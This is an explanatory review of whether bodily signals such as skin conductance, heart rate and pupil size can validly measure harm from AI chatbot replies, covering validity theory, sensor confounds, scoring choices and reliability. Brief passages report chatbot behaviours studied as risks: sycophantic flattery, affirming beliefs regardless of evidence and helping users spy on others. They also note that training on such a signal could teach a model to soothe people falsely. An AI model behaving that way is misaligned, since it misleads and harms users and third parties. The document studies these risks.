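# Construct validity of physiological measures as indicators of harm from AI content

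## What a physiological harm measure claims to measure

A physiological harm metric is a score that researchers compute from people's bodily signals and interpret as the amount of harm a piece of content does. The signals include sweating, heartbeat, pupil size, facial muscle activity and brain waves. The content may be a meme, a news article or the output of an AI system. Interest in these metrics comes largely from the fact that bodily signals are easier to observe than harm. Whether the signals can stand in for harm is a question of construct validity, which is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the concept it is named after.

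In a simple case, a volunteer with two electrodes on her fingers reads a chatbot's reply to her question about a recent break-up. A few seconds in, her skin conductance jumps, and an evaluator watching the trace records the reply as harmful. *The Validity of Physiological Measures to Identify Differences in Intrinsic Cognitive Load* (Ayres, Lee and colleagues, 2021) explains that the sweat glands of the palms respond to psychological stress. Sweat lets current pass more easily through the skin.

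### From the reply to the verdict

That verdict depends on five steps, and each of them could fail.

1. Content to interpretation: the volunteer takes the words in a particular sense. Advice to stop texting her ex may strike her as sensible or as a scolding.
2. Interpretation to mental state: what she understood upsets her, rather than surprising her, amusing her or making her think hard.
3. Mental state to bodily signal: being upset sets off the sweat glands, and nothing else did so in those seconds, such as a deep breath or a slammed door.
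4. Signal to score: software picks the jump out of the trace, subtracts a baseline and produces a number that means the same for her as for other readers.
5. Score to verdict: a number above some threshold counts as harm, and as harm that the reply did, not the break-up.

The first three steps are causal and lead from the content on the screen to a signal measured at the skin. The evaluator observes only the signal and must work backwards, inferring a mental state because the signal often accompanies it. Psychologists call this reverse inference, and it works well only if other states seldom produce the same signal. The last step, unlike the first three, requires a value judgment about what should count as harm, which even a clean recording cannot settle.

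Doubts about each step compound. If each of the five steps held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold in about a third of cases.

### Why evaluators want one

The obvious alternative to a physiological measure is to ask people, but people disagree. Six annotators labelled each of the 3,984 memes used in *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (Arcos, Rosso and Gomis-Vicent, 2026). Their agreement on whether a meme was sexist was 0.282, where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity, and it fell to 0.103 for the category of misogyny and non-sexual violence. Arcos and colleagues take this as a reason to record viewers' physiological reactions, which they call "objectively measurable and less ambiguous than conscious interpretations". UNED, the Spanish university behind the EXIST 2026 competition in sexism detection, likewise presents its sensor recordings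 as a view of how users "unconsciously process and react". However, Arcos and colleagues still relied on the annotators' ratings, because they trained and scored their system against the majority vote.

People may also be unable to report how content affects them. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which readers did little better than chance at telling AI-written news from human-written news, while models that used their gaze and physiological signals could predict the source. The experiment concerned authorship rather than harm, but it suggests that physiological signals can contain information people cannot report. Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, add that ratings are collected afterward and convey little about what a person felt during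 the exchange.

Software that analyses only the text has a different weakness, because it has no information about the reader. In the University of Oxford's announcement of SIM-VAIL, a stress test of chatbots, lead author Veith Weilnhammer said that safety "depends on who the user is and how the conversation develops". *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem, noting that an affectionate or flattering line may be benign once but damaging as part of a pattern. Akpinar and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, therefore detect eight kinds of chatbot behaviour that could plausibly lead to harm, instead of trying to measure harm itself in chat logs. They warn that a single detection is not evidence that anyone was hurt. Putting a sensor on the user is the opposite response to the problem, and looks like a way to supply the missing context.

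### What the score would be for

How accurate a physiological score must be depends on its use. Comparing two models requires the least accuracy, because an evaluator can reduce random error by averaging over many readers and replies. Averaging does not reduce systematic error. If one model writes longer or odder replies, and length or oddity makes people sweat, the comparison will be off by the same amount however many volunteers take part. In a related comparison, of people working with and without the AI assistant Copilot, *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025) found no significant change in heart rate, heart rate variability (variation in the time between successive heartbeats) or skin conductance. The paper concludes that stress, as measured by these signals, stayed the same. The signals may instead have been too coarse to show a difference, and it is impossible to tell from the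 recordings alone which explanation is correct.

A physiological measure used to flag individual AI outputs has to be accurate for each one, because errors can't average out as they can across many outputs. The score may come from only a handful of readers, and a false alarm may block a useful reply.

A physiological measure used to monitor users is meant to assess the person rather than the content. Its score must mean the same thing for the same person from week to week, and it must separate the chatbot's effect from the effects of work, illness and poor sleep. *MEM-STRESS* (2026), for example, is a longitudinal field study of a stress-management chatbot that uses data from a wearable device to guide the help it gives users. Attributing a user's stress to a particular reply would require much more evidence.

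A physiological harm measure has to meet the highest standard when it is used as a training signal, because training pushes a model towards whatever scores well, even for the wrong reason. A chatbot that learned to keep skin conductance low might stop being cruel, but it might also become dull or soothe people who ought to be alarmed. Researchers have begun to explore neural feedback of this sort, though for targets other than harm. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) proposes to guide the training of AI agents with fNIRS, a method that uses light to track blood oxygen in the brain. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a closely related use. It estimates a person's satisfaction from EEG, the brain's electrical activity at the scalp, and uses the estimate to steer an image generator while the generator runs.

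In a pilot study, Mihić Zidar and colleagues tried to detect whether a listener agrees with what an AI agent says. They built their detector from EEG recordings of two participants watching a cursor jump towards or away from a target on a grid. It classified the jumps with 67.4 and 64.1 per cent accuracy, against a threshold of 56.2 per cent for beating chance. When they ran it continuously, its output fluctuated throughout, even on the grid recordings, and they did not test it statistically in conversation. Even if the output had been steadier, accuracy on the grid could not show that the detector measures agreement with speech, because approving of a cursor's move and approving of a sentence may be different mental states.

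### Construct validity

Psychologists had already faced this problem with tests of traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the standard account in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They wrote that construct validation is necessary when someone interprets a test as a measure of a quality for which no single criterion is fully adequate. The investigator then needs a "rigorous (though perhaps probabilistic) chain of inference" from the score to the quality.

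In Cronbach and Meehl's hypothetical example, scores on test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Using the scores to predict sweating requires no interpretation. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety does, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might mind failing more. The investigator therefore gathers other evidence. X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but it has almost no relation to social class or vocational aim, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Confidence in the anxiety interpretation comes from the whole pattern, which Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, meaning the set of laws that tie a concept to other concepts and to things one can observe. Palm sweat is only one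 of several pieces of evidence in their example, whereas in the chatbot case it is the only one.

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned construct validity into a procedure that psychologists still use and refine. They distinguish reliability, the agreement between two very similar attempts to measure the same thing, from validity, which requires agreement between very different ones. A skin-conductance score is reliable if comparable AI replies produce similar scores in the same reader on different days. It has convergent validity, or agreement with different measures of the same concept, if readers later say that the high-scoring replies hurt them. It has discriminant validity, a lack of response to concepts outside its target, if it does not change when a reply is merely funny or hard to follow.

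Campbell and Fiske thought people neglected discriminant validity. In one of their examples, which used data from 1936, three parts of a test of "social intelligence" correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with unlike parts of a test of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.40. These correlations gave no evidence that the test measured a separate social ability. Similarly, if a harm score tracked reading difficulty as closely as it tracked reports of harm, those correlations would give no evidence that it measured harm separately from difficulty.

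Applied work also needs incremental validity, which is how much a measure improves prediction beyond cheaper measures already in use. Skin conductance has incremental validity if adding it to a text classifier and a one-question survey improves predictions of which readers will be worse off a month later.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, broadened validity to cover both what a score means and the actions people base on it, so the same physiological recording may support one use and not another. Messick describes two threats to validity, which can occur together in one measure. Construct underrepresentation means that the measure is too narrow. For example, a skin conductance score might miss a user's gradually growing dependence on a chatbot. Construct-irrelevant variance means that factors other than harm affect the score, such as a startling word.

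Ratings need not remain the final authority on harm. Advocates of physiological measures can cite the thermometer, an example from Cronbach and Meehl, as a precedent. People first judged heat by touch, and they accepted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with those judgments. It then replaced touch because observers agreed on its readings, because it revealed regularities such as stable melting points, and because a theory eventually explained why mercury expands. Sweat measurements could in principle replace harm ratings in the same way, but they would have to reveal order in the facts about harm that ratings leave unclear, and a theory would have to explain how they do so.

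In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers quantify construct validity the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject much of this approach. On their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Validity does not depend on correlations with other measures, so research should trace the process by which the attribute produces the score. Ayres and colleagues draw on both approaches to study cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. This is easy with cognitive load because almost anyone would agree that 12 × 8 + 14 + 11 × 2 takes more effort than 3 × 4 + 7, so an experimenter can raise the load at will and check whether the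 signal changes with it. Experimenters can't vary harm in the same way, partly for ethical reasons and partly because people mean different things by the word.

### Four senses of harm

Cronbach and Meehl noted that if one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces one that a test works will convince the other that it does not. The definition of chatbot harm is similarly unsettled. A workshop co-hosted by the Stanford Center for Digital Health put defining and categorising such harms ahead of measuring them, and its report calls for clearer taxonomies.

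"Harm" can refer to at least four things. Momentary distress is an unpleasant state during or just after exposure, and it may leave no lasting effect. Offence is a judgement that content insults or demeans someone. A person can take offence calmly, and on behalf of a group she does not belong to, but a report of an earthquake may distress her without offending anyone. Lasting psychological injury continues after the exposure, for instance as persistent anxiety or worsening depression. The fourth is damage the person does not notice, such as acting on false medical advice or drifting away from friends.

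The word "harm", used without a qualifier, is best reserved for a setback to a person's health, interests or standing, whether or not the person feels it at the time. Distress and offence do not necessarily involve such a setback.

Harm that people don't notice is hard for any sensor to detect. Akpinar and colleagues look for behaviours such as a chatbot presenting itself as better than human company or promising to support the user's beliefs whatever the evidence. The user may enjoy both. They also look for a chatbot helping the user spy on someone else, in which case the person harmed never reads the reply and isn't connected to the sensor.

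The two accounts of validity also differ on delayed harm. Borsboom and colleagues require that the attribute being measured cause changes in the measure. Distress could meet this requirement because it occurs along with the signal and could cause it. An injury that develops next month cannot cause sweat today, so on their account skin conductance might predict the injury but could not measure it. Cronbach and Meehl could count a dependable prediction as one more relation in the network that supports the measure's validity. On either account, researchers have to follow up with the readers weeks later to find out how they are.

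### Arousal and valence

Even momentary distress has two components, arousal and valence, and a signal may reflect one without the other. Arousal is how activated a person is, and valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the experience is. Terror and elation are both high in arousal but opposite in valence, while gloom is unpleasant but often involves little arousal. *Designing Task-Induced Arousal* (2026) relies on this distinction, noting that a challenging task can raise arousal and effort without making people feel very bad. If the volunteer's jump in conductance shows arousal, it still doesn't show whether the reply upset or engrossed her.

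It is also unclear which facts a harm score should match. *Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load* (2026) reports an experiment in which 29 people answered questions on a screen while the researchers varied difficulty and time pressure. The researchers built some models to predict the conditions they had imposed and others to predict the stress and difficulty participants reported, because the two can differ. Anyone who builds a harm score faces the same choice. A score fitted to experts' judgments of which replies are harmful estimates something different from a score fitted to readers' reports of being upset, even when both use signals from the same electrodes.

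## What the sensors record and what moves each signal

Steps three and four of the inference, from mental state to bodily signal and from signal to score, depend on physiology and data processing. The main difficulty is that the signals also change for reasons unrelated to what a person is reading, because sweat glands cool the skin, the heart pumps blood and the pupil controls how much light enters the eye.

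The autonomic nervous system regulates the heart, sweat glands, pupils and gut without deliberate control. Its sympathetic branch generally prepares the body for action, and its parasympathetic branch generally supports rest and digestion. The other signals come from facial muscles, the brain and cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress.

| Signal | Source and nerve supply | Unit | Typical delay after an event |
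|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodermal activity | Sweat glands; sympathetic nerves | microsiemens (µS) | Rise begins after 1–3 s and peaks 1–3 s later |
| Heart rate | The heart's pacemaker; both branches | beats per minute | Under 1 s (parasympathetic), several seconds (sympathetic) |
| Heart rate variability | The same pacemaker; mainly parasympathetic | milliseconds, for the commonest index | Usually needs a minute or more of heartbeats |
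| Pupil size | Two muscles of the iris, one for each branch | millimetres | 0.2 s for light; 1–2 s to peak for mental events |
| Facial electromyography | Brow and cheek muscles; facial nerve | microvolts | 0.3–1 s |
| Startle blink | Muscle around the eye; facial nerve | microvolts | Under 0.1 s after a sudden noise |
| EEG band power | Nerve cells in the brain's outer layer | microvolts squared | Under 1 s, but a stable estimate takes longer |
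| Cortisol | Adrenal glands; hormones from the brain | nanomoles per litre | Peaks in saliva after 20–30 min |

These delays matter because a reader may have moved on to later text by the time a signal changes. If she spends 20 seconds on a chatbot's reply and her skin conductance starts to rise at second 12, the likely cause is something she read around second 10. Nobody could trace a rise in cortisol to a phrase, or even to one reply in a longer conversation.

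### Skin conductance

Skin conductance is physiologically simpler than heart or pupil signals because only sympathetic nerves drive the sweat glands. Researchers separate the skin conductance level, which drifts slowly, from skin conductance responses, which are rises lasting a few seconds. *The Electrodermal System*, by Dawson, Schell and Filion, describes electrodermal activity as one of the most widely used response systems in psychophysiology and adds that some might say "abused".

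Laboratories usually put the electrodes on the fingers or palm. *Electrodermal Activity Analysis at Different Body Locations* (Gamboa, Varandas and colleagues, 2025) cites figures of 600 to 700 sweat glands per square centimetre on the palms and soles, compared with 181 on the forehead and 64 on the back.

Skin conductance at the palm responds to many things besides distress. *Rapid, Large, and Synchronous Sweat and Cardiovascular Responses Upon Minor Stimuli* reports recordings from 13 healthy people as they sat up, took deep breaths, heard a sound and did a mental task. Palm conductance rose every time, and the average curve for the mental task was almost identical to the curve for the sound. *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment* notes that heat also makes people sweat, often before they notice any discomfort. Caffeine raises skin conductance too, so Gamboa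 and colleagues admitted only people who had gone three hours without it. Talking changes a person's breathing, and moving a finger can shift an electrode. A laboratory can control most of these factors, but someone chatting to an AI system at home may have just had coffee or be sitting in a warm room.

### Heart rate and heart rate variability

Heart rate is harder to interpret because the parasympathetic branch of the autonomic nervous system slows the heart, through the vagus nerve, while the sympathetic branch speeds it up. Suppose a heart would beat 100 times a minute with no nerve input. If the vagus nerve lowers the rate by 30 and the sympathetic nerves raise it by 5, the result is 75. If the vagus nerve lowers it by 45 and the sympathetic nerves raise it by 20, the result is still 75, even though both branches are much more active. (The real effects don't simply add up, but the ambiguity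 is the same.) An upsetting reply could therefore change the activity of both branches without changing heart rate. A faster heart rate could mean more sympathetic activity or only less vagal activity. Korkmaz, Knauth and colleagues (2025) note in *Ambulatory physiological measures obtained under naturalistic urban mobility conditions have acceptable reliability* that the branches can work against each other, together or independently.

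Heart rate variability partly separates the effects of the vagus nerve on the heart from those of the sympathetic nerves. Its most common measure, RMSSD, mainly reflects vagal activity. Software finds the intervals between heartbeats, squares the differences between neighbouring intervals, averages the squares and takes the square root. For intervals of 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds, the differences are 50, −60 and 50, and RMSSD is about 54 milliseconds. Heart rate is 60,000 divided by the average interval in milliseconds, which here is about 73 beats per minute.

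Now suppose the sensor places one beat 100 milliseconds too late, so that the intervals become 800, 950, 690 and 840. The average interval has not changed, so heart rate is still 73, but RMSSD rises to about 194. A longer recording would reduce the effect of this error, but measuring heart rate variability still requires much more precise timing than measuring heart rate.

Breathing directly affects heart rate variability because the heart speeds up when a person inhales and slows down when she exhales. Sinichi, Gevonden and Krabbendam (2025), in *Quality in Question*, recorded 40 people in eight conditions. Average RMSSD, a measure of this variability, was highest when participants breathed slowly to a set pace (75 milliseconds) and lowest when they cycled (7 milliseconds). A reader who sighs or reads aloud can therefore change her score even if her feelings about the text stay the same.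 Posture and fitness also affect variability. Zaehringer, Jennen-Steinmetz and colleagues (2020), in *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, report that heart rate returns to baseline while people look at a still picture but slows further if the picture moves, which complicates comparisons between memes and videos.

### Pupils, facial muscles and the startle blink

An eye tracker films the pupil, and software removes blinks, fills the gaps and subtracts the diameter recorded just before the event. One iris muscle, under parasympathetic control, narrows the pupil, and another, under sympathetic control, widens it. Light can change the pupil's diameter by several millimetres, whereas mental events usually change it by less than half a millimetre. Switching a chatbot to dark mode could therefore change the pupil's size more than anything the chatbot wrote. Matching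 the average brightness of two memes doesn't fully remove the effect of light, because viewers look at light and dark areas in different orders. Turning the eye away from the camera also changes the pupil's apparent size.

Facial electromyography records electrical activity in facial muscles, usually the corrugator supercilii, which draws the brows together, and the zygomaticus major, which raises the corners of the mouth. The electrodes detect movements too small to see. Software filters out slow drift and mains hum, makes all values positive, smooths them and compares the result with a baseline. Talking, chewing and squinting at a bright screen activate these muscles or nearby ones.

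Unlike the other signals, the startle blink requires a probe. While the participant looks at the content, the researcher plays a short burst of loud noise and measures how strongly the muscle around the eye contracts. Blink size depends on the loudness of the burst and on background noise, and it shrinks with repetition, so researchers usually standardise it within each person. They can take only a limited number of measurements, and each burst interrupts the participant's reading, which is what they are trying to study.

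These muscle measures do respond more consistently than autonomic measures when people try to dampen negative emotions. Zaehringer and colleagues combined 78 studies of such attempts and found medium-sized, consistent effects on frowning and startle. The effects on autonomic measures were small on average and varied widely between studies.

### Brain waves and cortisol

Software removes the signals produced by eye movements from an EEG recording and calculates the remaining signal's power in each frequency band, such as alpha (roughly 8 to 13 cycles per second). Closing the eyes raises alpha power sharply, and drowsiness also changes it. Clenching the jaw adds fast activity that can be mistaken for brain waves, and blinking adds slow waves.

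Cortisol is measured in saliva samples rather than by a sensor. It lags far behind events because the brain must first release hormones that prompt the adrenal glands to produce it. Its level peaks soon after waking and falls over the day, and food, caffeine, exercise, smoking and some contraceptives can alter it. Cortisol may help to compare whole sessions, provided they take place at the same time of day.

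### From a raw trace to a score

Suppose a reader's skin conductance is steady at 4.00 µS when a short reply appears. It begins to rise after 1.5 seconds and peaks at 4.09 µS after 3.5 seconds. With a second reply, whose hurtful phrase comes near the end, conductance begins to rise from 4.00 µS after 3.5 seconds and peaks at 4.16 µS after 6 seconds.

Researchers have to decide which rises to attribute to the content and how to measure them. *Conditional stimulus choices affect fear learning* takes the largest response that starts between 1 and 4 seconds after the stimulus and measures it from onset to peak. It then takes the square root, which reduces the influence of very large responses, and scales the result by the person's largest response in the experiment. *The physiological correlates of interpersonal space* uses the average of the preceding second as a baseline and takes the largest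 change between 0.5 and 4.5 seconds. It counts anything below 0.02 as zero and also takes the square root, but it does not describe scaling by the person's largest response.

If the reader's largest response of the day was 0.36 µS, and her conductance rises at a steady rate, the scores are as follows.

| | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Full rise | 0.09 µS | 0.16 µS |
| Response must start within 1–4 s; scaled to the person | 0.50 | 0.67 |
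| Change must occur within 0.5–4.5 s; not scaled | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The two methods give different answers about which reply is worse. The second window closes at 4.5 seconds, when conductance has risen by only 0.064 µS of the eventual 0.16 µS. Either window makes sense for a picture that appears all at once, but text has no single moment of onset. *Innovations in Electrodermal Activity Data Collection and Signal Processing* reports that even for simple stimuli, the delay before the response differs between touch, sound and vision.

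Scaling to the person can also reverse a result. Imagine another reader who responds to the first reply with 0.04 µS and whose largest response all day is 0.09 µS. Before scaling, she scores lower than the original reader (0.20 against 0.30), but after scaling she scores higher (0.67 against 0.50). Scaling removes irrelevant differences, such as how many sweat glands lie under the electrode, but it can also hide a real difference in how upset two people were. It also depends heavily on a single response, the person's largest. In a fear experiment this is usually the response to a deliberately unpleasant stimulus, but in a study of chatbot replies it might be a response to a cough.

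A stricter threshold would also exclude her 0.04 µS response. *Validity Assessment of Wrist-Worn Electrodermal Activity Measurement* (Peeters, Dirks and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.01 to 0.05 µS as the conventional range for thresholds, and Gamboa and colleagues cite thresholds as high as 0.3 µS. The threshold can also determine whose data are analyzed. *Behavioral pattern separation is associated with neural and electrodermal correlates* excluded 12 of 72 people from its skin conductance analysis because they produced fewer than two responses above 0.02 µS to an unpleasant stimulus.

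Sjouwerman, Illius and colleagues (2022) tested how much such choices matter in *A data multiverse analysis investigating non-model based SCR quantification approaches*, rescoring one fear-learning data set of 118 people in hundreds of ways. The main effect stayed about the same size across 150 combinations of baseline and window, but mathematical transformations had a strong impact. The methods agreed well on responses to the unpleasant stimulus and its warning signal, but only moderately or poorly on responses to the safety signal, where software often picked the wrong peak. Like the safety signal, most chatbot replies probably produce weak responses, so their scores may be especially sensitive to the method.

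Researchers who study heat pain can compare scoring methods against the temperature of the stimulus and participants' pain ratings. *A multiverse approach to heat-evoked skin conductance analysis* tested 18 scores in eight studies with 567 participants, and found the closest association with pain when software scored the responses and people excluded faulty trials. Harm has no such reference, so a researcher who picks whichever method best separates "harmful" from "harmless" replies is partly assuming the result. Choosing the method in advance would prevent this. The Society for Psychophysiological Research lists measurement guidelines for skin conductance, the heart and the pupil among its *Guidelines Papers*, but Schnizer, Mitrevska and colleagues (2026), in *PhysioCHI*, say that research on human-computer interaction still lacks shared standards.

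### Wrist devices and laboratory equipment

Wristbands are the obvious way to monitor people outside a laboratory, and they can measure resting heart rate well. Sinichi and colleagues compared four optical devices with an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity. Heart rate from the EmbracePlus, a wristband marketed to researchers, correlated at 0.99 with the electrocardiogram while people sat quietly. For heart rate variability, the correlation was 0.79 at rest and 0.31 when participants did mental arithmetic, still seated. The slight movements involved in listening and responding seem to have disturbed the signal. A consumer ear clip measured heart rate variability better, with correlations of 0.95 at rest and 0.63 during arithmetic. Only 15% of the EmbracePlus recordings made during slow walking were of acceptable quality.

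Skin conductance at the wrist is less dependable. Peeters and colleagues fitted 53 people with an EmbracePlus and a second research device, the Shimmer3, on the same wrist, and excluded 12 because of poor signals. In the remaining 41, the average correlation between the two recordings was 0.30, and in seven people it was negative. Both devices registered a response to a strong stressor, walking along a virtual plank 80 storeys up. During a milder stressor, naming the ink colour of mismatched colour words, the Shimmer3 recorded increases on all four measures. The EmbracePlus recorded increases in average conductance measures but not in the number or total size of responses above 0.01 µS. A researcher using only the EmbracePlus could have reached opposite conclusions about whether the task raised skin conductance, depending on the measure.

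Both devices in that experiment were worn on the wrist, so it does not show how either compares with measurement at the palm. *Development of a Small Footprint Device for Measuring Electrodermal Activity* reports virtually no change at the wrist when a clear response appeared at the palm. *Wrist-Worn Sensor Validation for Heart Rate Variability and Electrodermal Activity Detection* found no relevant correlation between wrist and finger signals in a driving study, though the finger signal was often flat or corrupted.

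*Reliability Assessment of Wearable Technologies for Physiological Measurements* (Brandebusemeyer, Georgi and Arnrich, 2026) reports more favourable results. The wearables tested, which included a finger-based sensor and a consumer smartwatch, all captured large changes between conditions such as rest and exercise. They were less sensitive to differences between easier and harder versions of a memory task. Using wearables to tell two chatbot replies apart is likely to be more like distinguishing versions of the memory task than distinguishing rest from exercise.

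### Test-retest reliability

A score can also be unreliable because the same person responds differently from one day to the next. Korkmaz and colleagues had 26 people walk the same 30-minute city route twice, six to eight days apart, with skin conductance electrodes on the palm. The correlation between the two days was 0.53 for heart rate, 0.50 for heart rate variability and 0.53 for skin conductance level. It was 0.60 for the size of skin conductance responses but only 0.28 for their number. Participants had fasted before one of the walks, which may have lowered these correlations. Korkmaz and colleagues cite laboratory reliabilities of 0.74 for heart rate and 0.78 for heart rate variability.

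Reliability also depends on the task. In *Reliability of task-based fMRI in the dorsal horn*, the reliability of responses to painful heat across two days was 0.77 for skin conductance and 0.34 for the pupil. *Measures of Listening Effort Are Multidimensional* found the reverse in 30 listeners, with reliability that was excellent for the pupil, good for EEG alpha power and fair for skin conductance. These results may not hold for people reading a chatbot's replies.

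The highest figures come from *Reliability of Physiological Responses Induced by Basic Emotions* (Jang, Byun and colleagues, 2019), in which 12 students watched emotional film clips in ten weekly sessions. Reliability exceeded 0.90 for skin conductance level and heart rate during the clips. The paper describes these as single-session figures, but they almost match its figures for Cronbach's alpha, which describes all ten sessions combined. If they too describe the combined sessions, the reliability of one session would be nearer 0.66. The figures are also for levels rather than reactions, so a student whose heart always beats fast will look consistent whether or not the films affect her.

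A reaction is calculated as the difference between two measurements, and differences are often less reliable than the measurements. Suppose an evaluator records each person's skin conductance response to two replies. The two sets of responses have equal spread, each has a reliability of 0.80, and they correlate at 0.70. The reliability of the difference is then (0.80 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70), or only 0.33. Subtraction removes the person's general tendency to sweat, which is most of what the two recordings share, but leaves the noise.

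### How low reliability limits correlation with harm

Random error weakens a score's correlation with everything else, including harm. It adds to the spread of the scores without adding to what they share with harm, and a correlation is the shared part divided by the spread. The result is the attenuation formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the harm measure)

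The table applies it to some of the reliabilities above, assuming that researchers measure harm with a questionnaire whose reliability is 0.80.

| Physiological score | Reliability | Highest possible correlation | Observed if the true correlation is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of skin conductance responses, city walk | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Heart rate variability, city walk | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
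| Size of skin conductance responses, city walk | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Skin conductance response to painful heat | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

Random measurement error would limit the observed correlation between the number of skin conductance responses and measured harm to about 0.47, even if the true correlation were perfect. If the true correlation were 0.60, the observed correlation would be 0.28, and the number of responses would account for about 8% of the variation in measured harm. A study would then need about 95 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the relationship, compared with about 20 if both measures were free of error.

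Researchers can use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation, which is useful for theory but does not help an evaluator who must judge a reply from the noisy score. The evaluator can get a more reliable score by averaging several sessions. If one session has a reliability of 0.28, the average of four comparable sessions has a reliability of about 0.61. The sessions would need different replies of a similar kind, because a first reading cannot be repeated.

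The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a hot room makes people sweat and also worsens their mood when they fill in the questionnaire, the two measures will correlate partly because of the heat, and the observed correlation could be higher than the true one.

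## Whether emotions have distinct autonomic patterns

A physiological recording, however reliable, can identify upset readers only if being upset affects the body differently from being amused or absorbed. The strongest version of this idea is autonomic specificity, the claim that each emotion has its own pattern of autonomic activity. If the claim is true, an evaluator with enough sensors could tell a frightened reader from an angry or delighted one, and then decide which of those reactions to count as signs of harm.

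Psychologists have argued about whether emotions have distinct bodily patterns since 1884, when William James proposed that the feeling of an emotion is the perception of changes in one's own body. James expected those changes to vary greatly between people, but thought that different people's anger was still similar enough to share a name. The physiologist Walter Cannon disagreed. According to *Understanding Emotions* (2021), he held that every emotional event affecting the sympathetic nerves produces the same general arousal. Part of his reasoning no longer holds, because, as Kreibig (2010) explains in *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion*, separate nerve pathways supply the different organs and the nervous system can activate them selectively. The body could therefore produce a distinct pattern for each emotion, although this doesn't show that it does.

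### The 1983 experiment

Most modern claims of specificity come from basic emotion theory, which holds that a small set of emotions, usually including anger, fear, sadness, disgust and happiness, evolved as distinct responses to recurring situations. In *An argument for basic emotions*, Ekman (1992) recalls that after finding evidence that some facial expressions are universal, he adopted this view and concluded that a scale from pleasant to unpleasant could not capture the differences among emotions.

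In *Autonomic Nervous System Activity Distinguishes among Emotions*, Ekman, Levenson and Friesen (1983) tested whether emotions differ in their autonomic patterns. They recruited 12 professional actors and four scientists who studied the face, and recorded heart rate, the temperature of each hand, skin resistance (the inverse of skin conductance) and forearm muscle tension. Each participant produced six emotions in two ways. In one task, a coach told them which facial muscles to contract, without naming an emotion, and they held the expression for ten seconds. In the other, they relived a past emotional experience for 30 seconds and rated how strongly they felt the emotion.

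Averaged across the tasks, heart rate rose by 8.0 beats per minute in both anger and fear, but by only 2.6 in happiness. The fingers warmed by about 0.1°C in anger and cooled slightly in happiness. In the facial task, heart rate rose more in anger, fear and sadness than in disgust, and finger temperature distinguished anger from fear and sadness. In the reliving task, skin resistance dropped more in sadness than in fear, anger or disgust, although according to a note in the paper, a large value in the sadness data was due to one outlying participant.

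These results depend on which trials the researchers kept. They used a relived emotion only if the participant rated it at or above the midpoint of the scale and reported no other emotion of similar strength, which left 55.8% of the data. When they included all the trials, positive and negative emotions still differed, but every distinction among the negative emotions disappeared. Ekman and colleagues took this as evidence that researchers must verify that the intended emotion occurred. That is reasonable in an experiment on the nature of emotion, but an evaluator of chatbot replies could apply the same filter only by asking readers what they felt. Their answers would then supply much of the information that the sensors were supposed to provide. Readers also often feel several emotions at once. The volunteer who reads a chatbot's reply about her break-up may be about equally sad, angry and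 relieved, and the 1983 analysis would have discarded her data.

The same three researchers published a follow-up in 1990. *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, a textbook chapter that reproduces the follow-up's results, reports that heart rate again rose in anger, fear and sadness without differing significantly among the three emotions.

### Why emotions might need different patterns

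The psychologist Gerhard Stemmler has given the main theoretical argument for specificity, which Kreibig summarises. Emotions have different goals, which require different actions. The body has to prepare for an action before it begins, and protect itself meanwhile, so each emotion should bring its own autonomic adjustments. In experiments, these adjustments occurred even in paralysed animals, which is evidence that they are preparation and not just a by-product of moving.

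Stemmler does not expect the pattern to be easy to see, because a recording made during an emotion combines three influences. These are factors unrelated to the emotion, such as posture and room temperature, the demands of acting on the emotion in that particular situation, and the emotion's own contribution. Only the emotion's own contribution should stay the same across situations, and once a person starts to act, the body's responses mainly support the action. Stemmler therefore recommends recording many signals together and looking for a joint pattern.

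Emotions may produce distinct autonomic patterns by preparing the body for action, but this argument is less persuasive for reading than for physical danger. Someone angry at an attacker may need to fight, but someone angry at a chatbot can at most type a reply or close the window, so their autonomic pattern may be faint.

### The patterns in Kreibig's review

Kreibig compiled the results of 134 publications on healthy people. For each emotion and signal, the review gives the direction of change that most studies reported, if at least three agreed. The table simplifies the findings for four negative emotions.

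| Emotion | Heart rate | Heart rate variability | Skin conductance | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Up | Down | Up | Blood vessels resist flow more; faster breathing |
| Fear | Up | Down | Up | Blood vessels resist flow less; faster breathing, shorter exhalation |
| Disgust at contamination | Up or unchanged | Up | Up | Faster breathing, shorter inhalation |
| Disgust at injury | Down | Unchanged | Up | Weaker sympathetic influence on the heart |
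| Sadness at a loss still to come | Up | Mixed | Up | Resembles anxiety |
| Sadness at a loss that has happened | Down | Up or unchanged | Down | Lower blood pressure |

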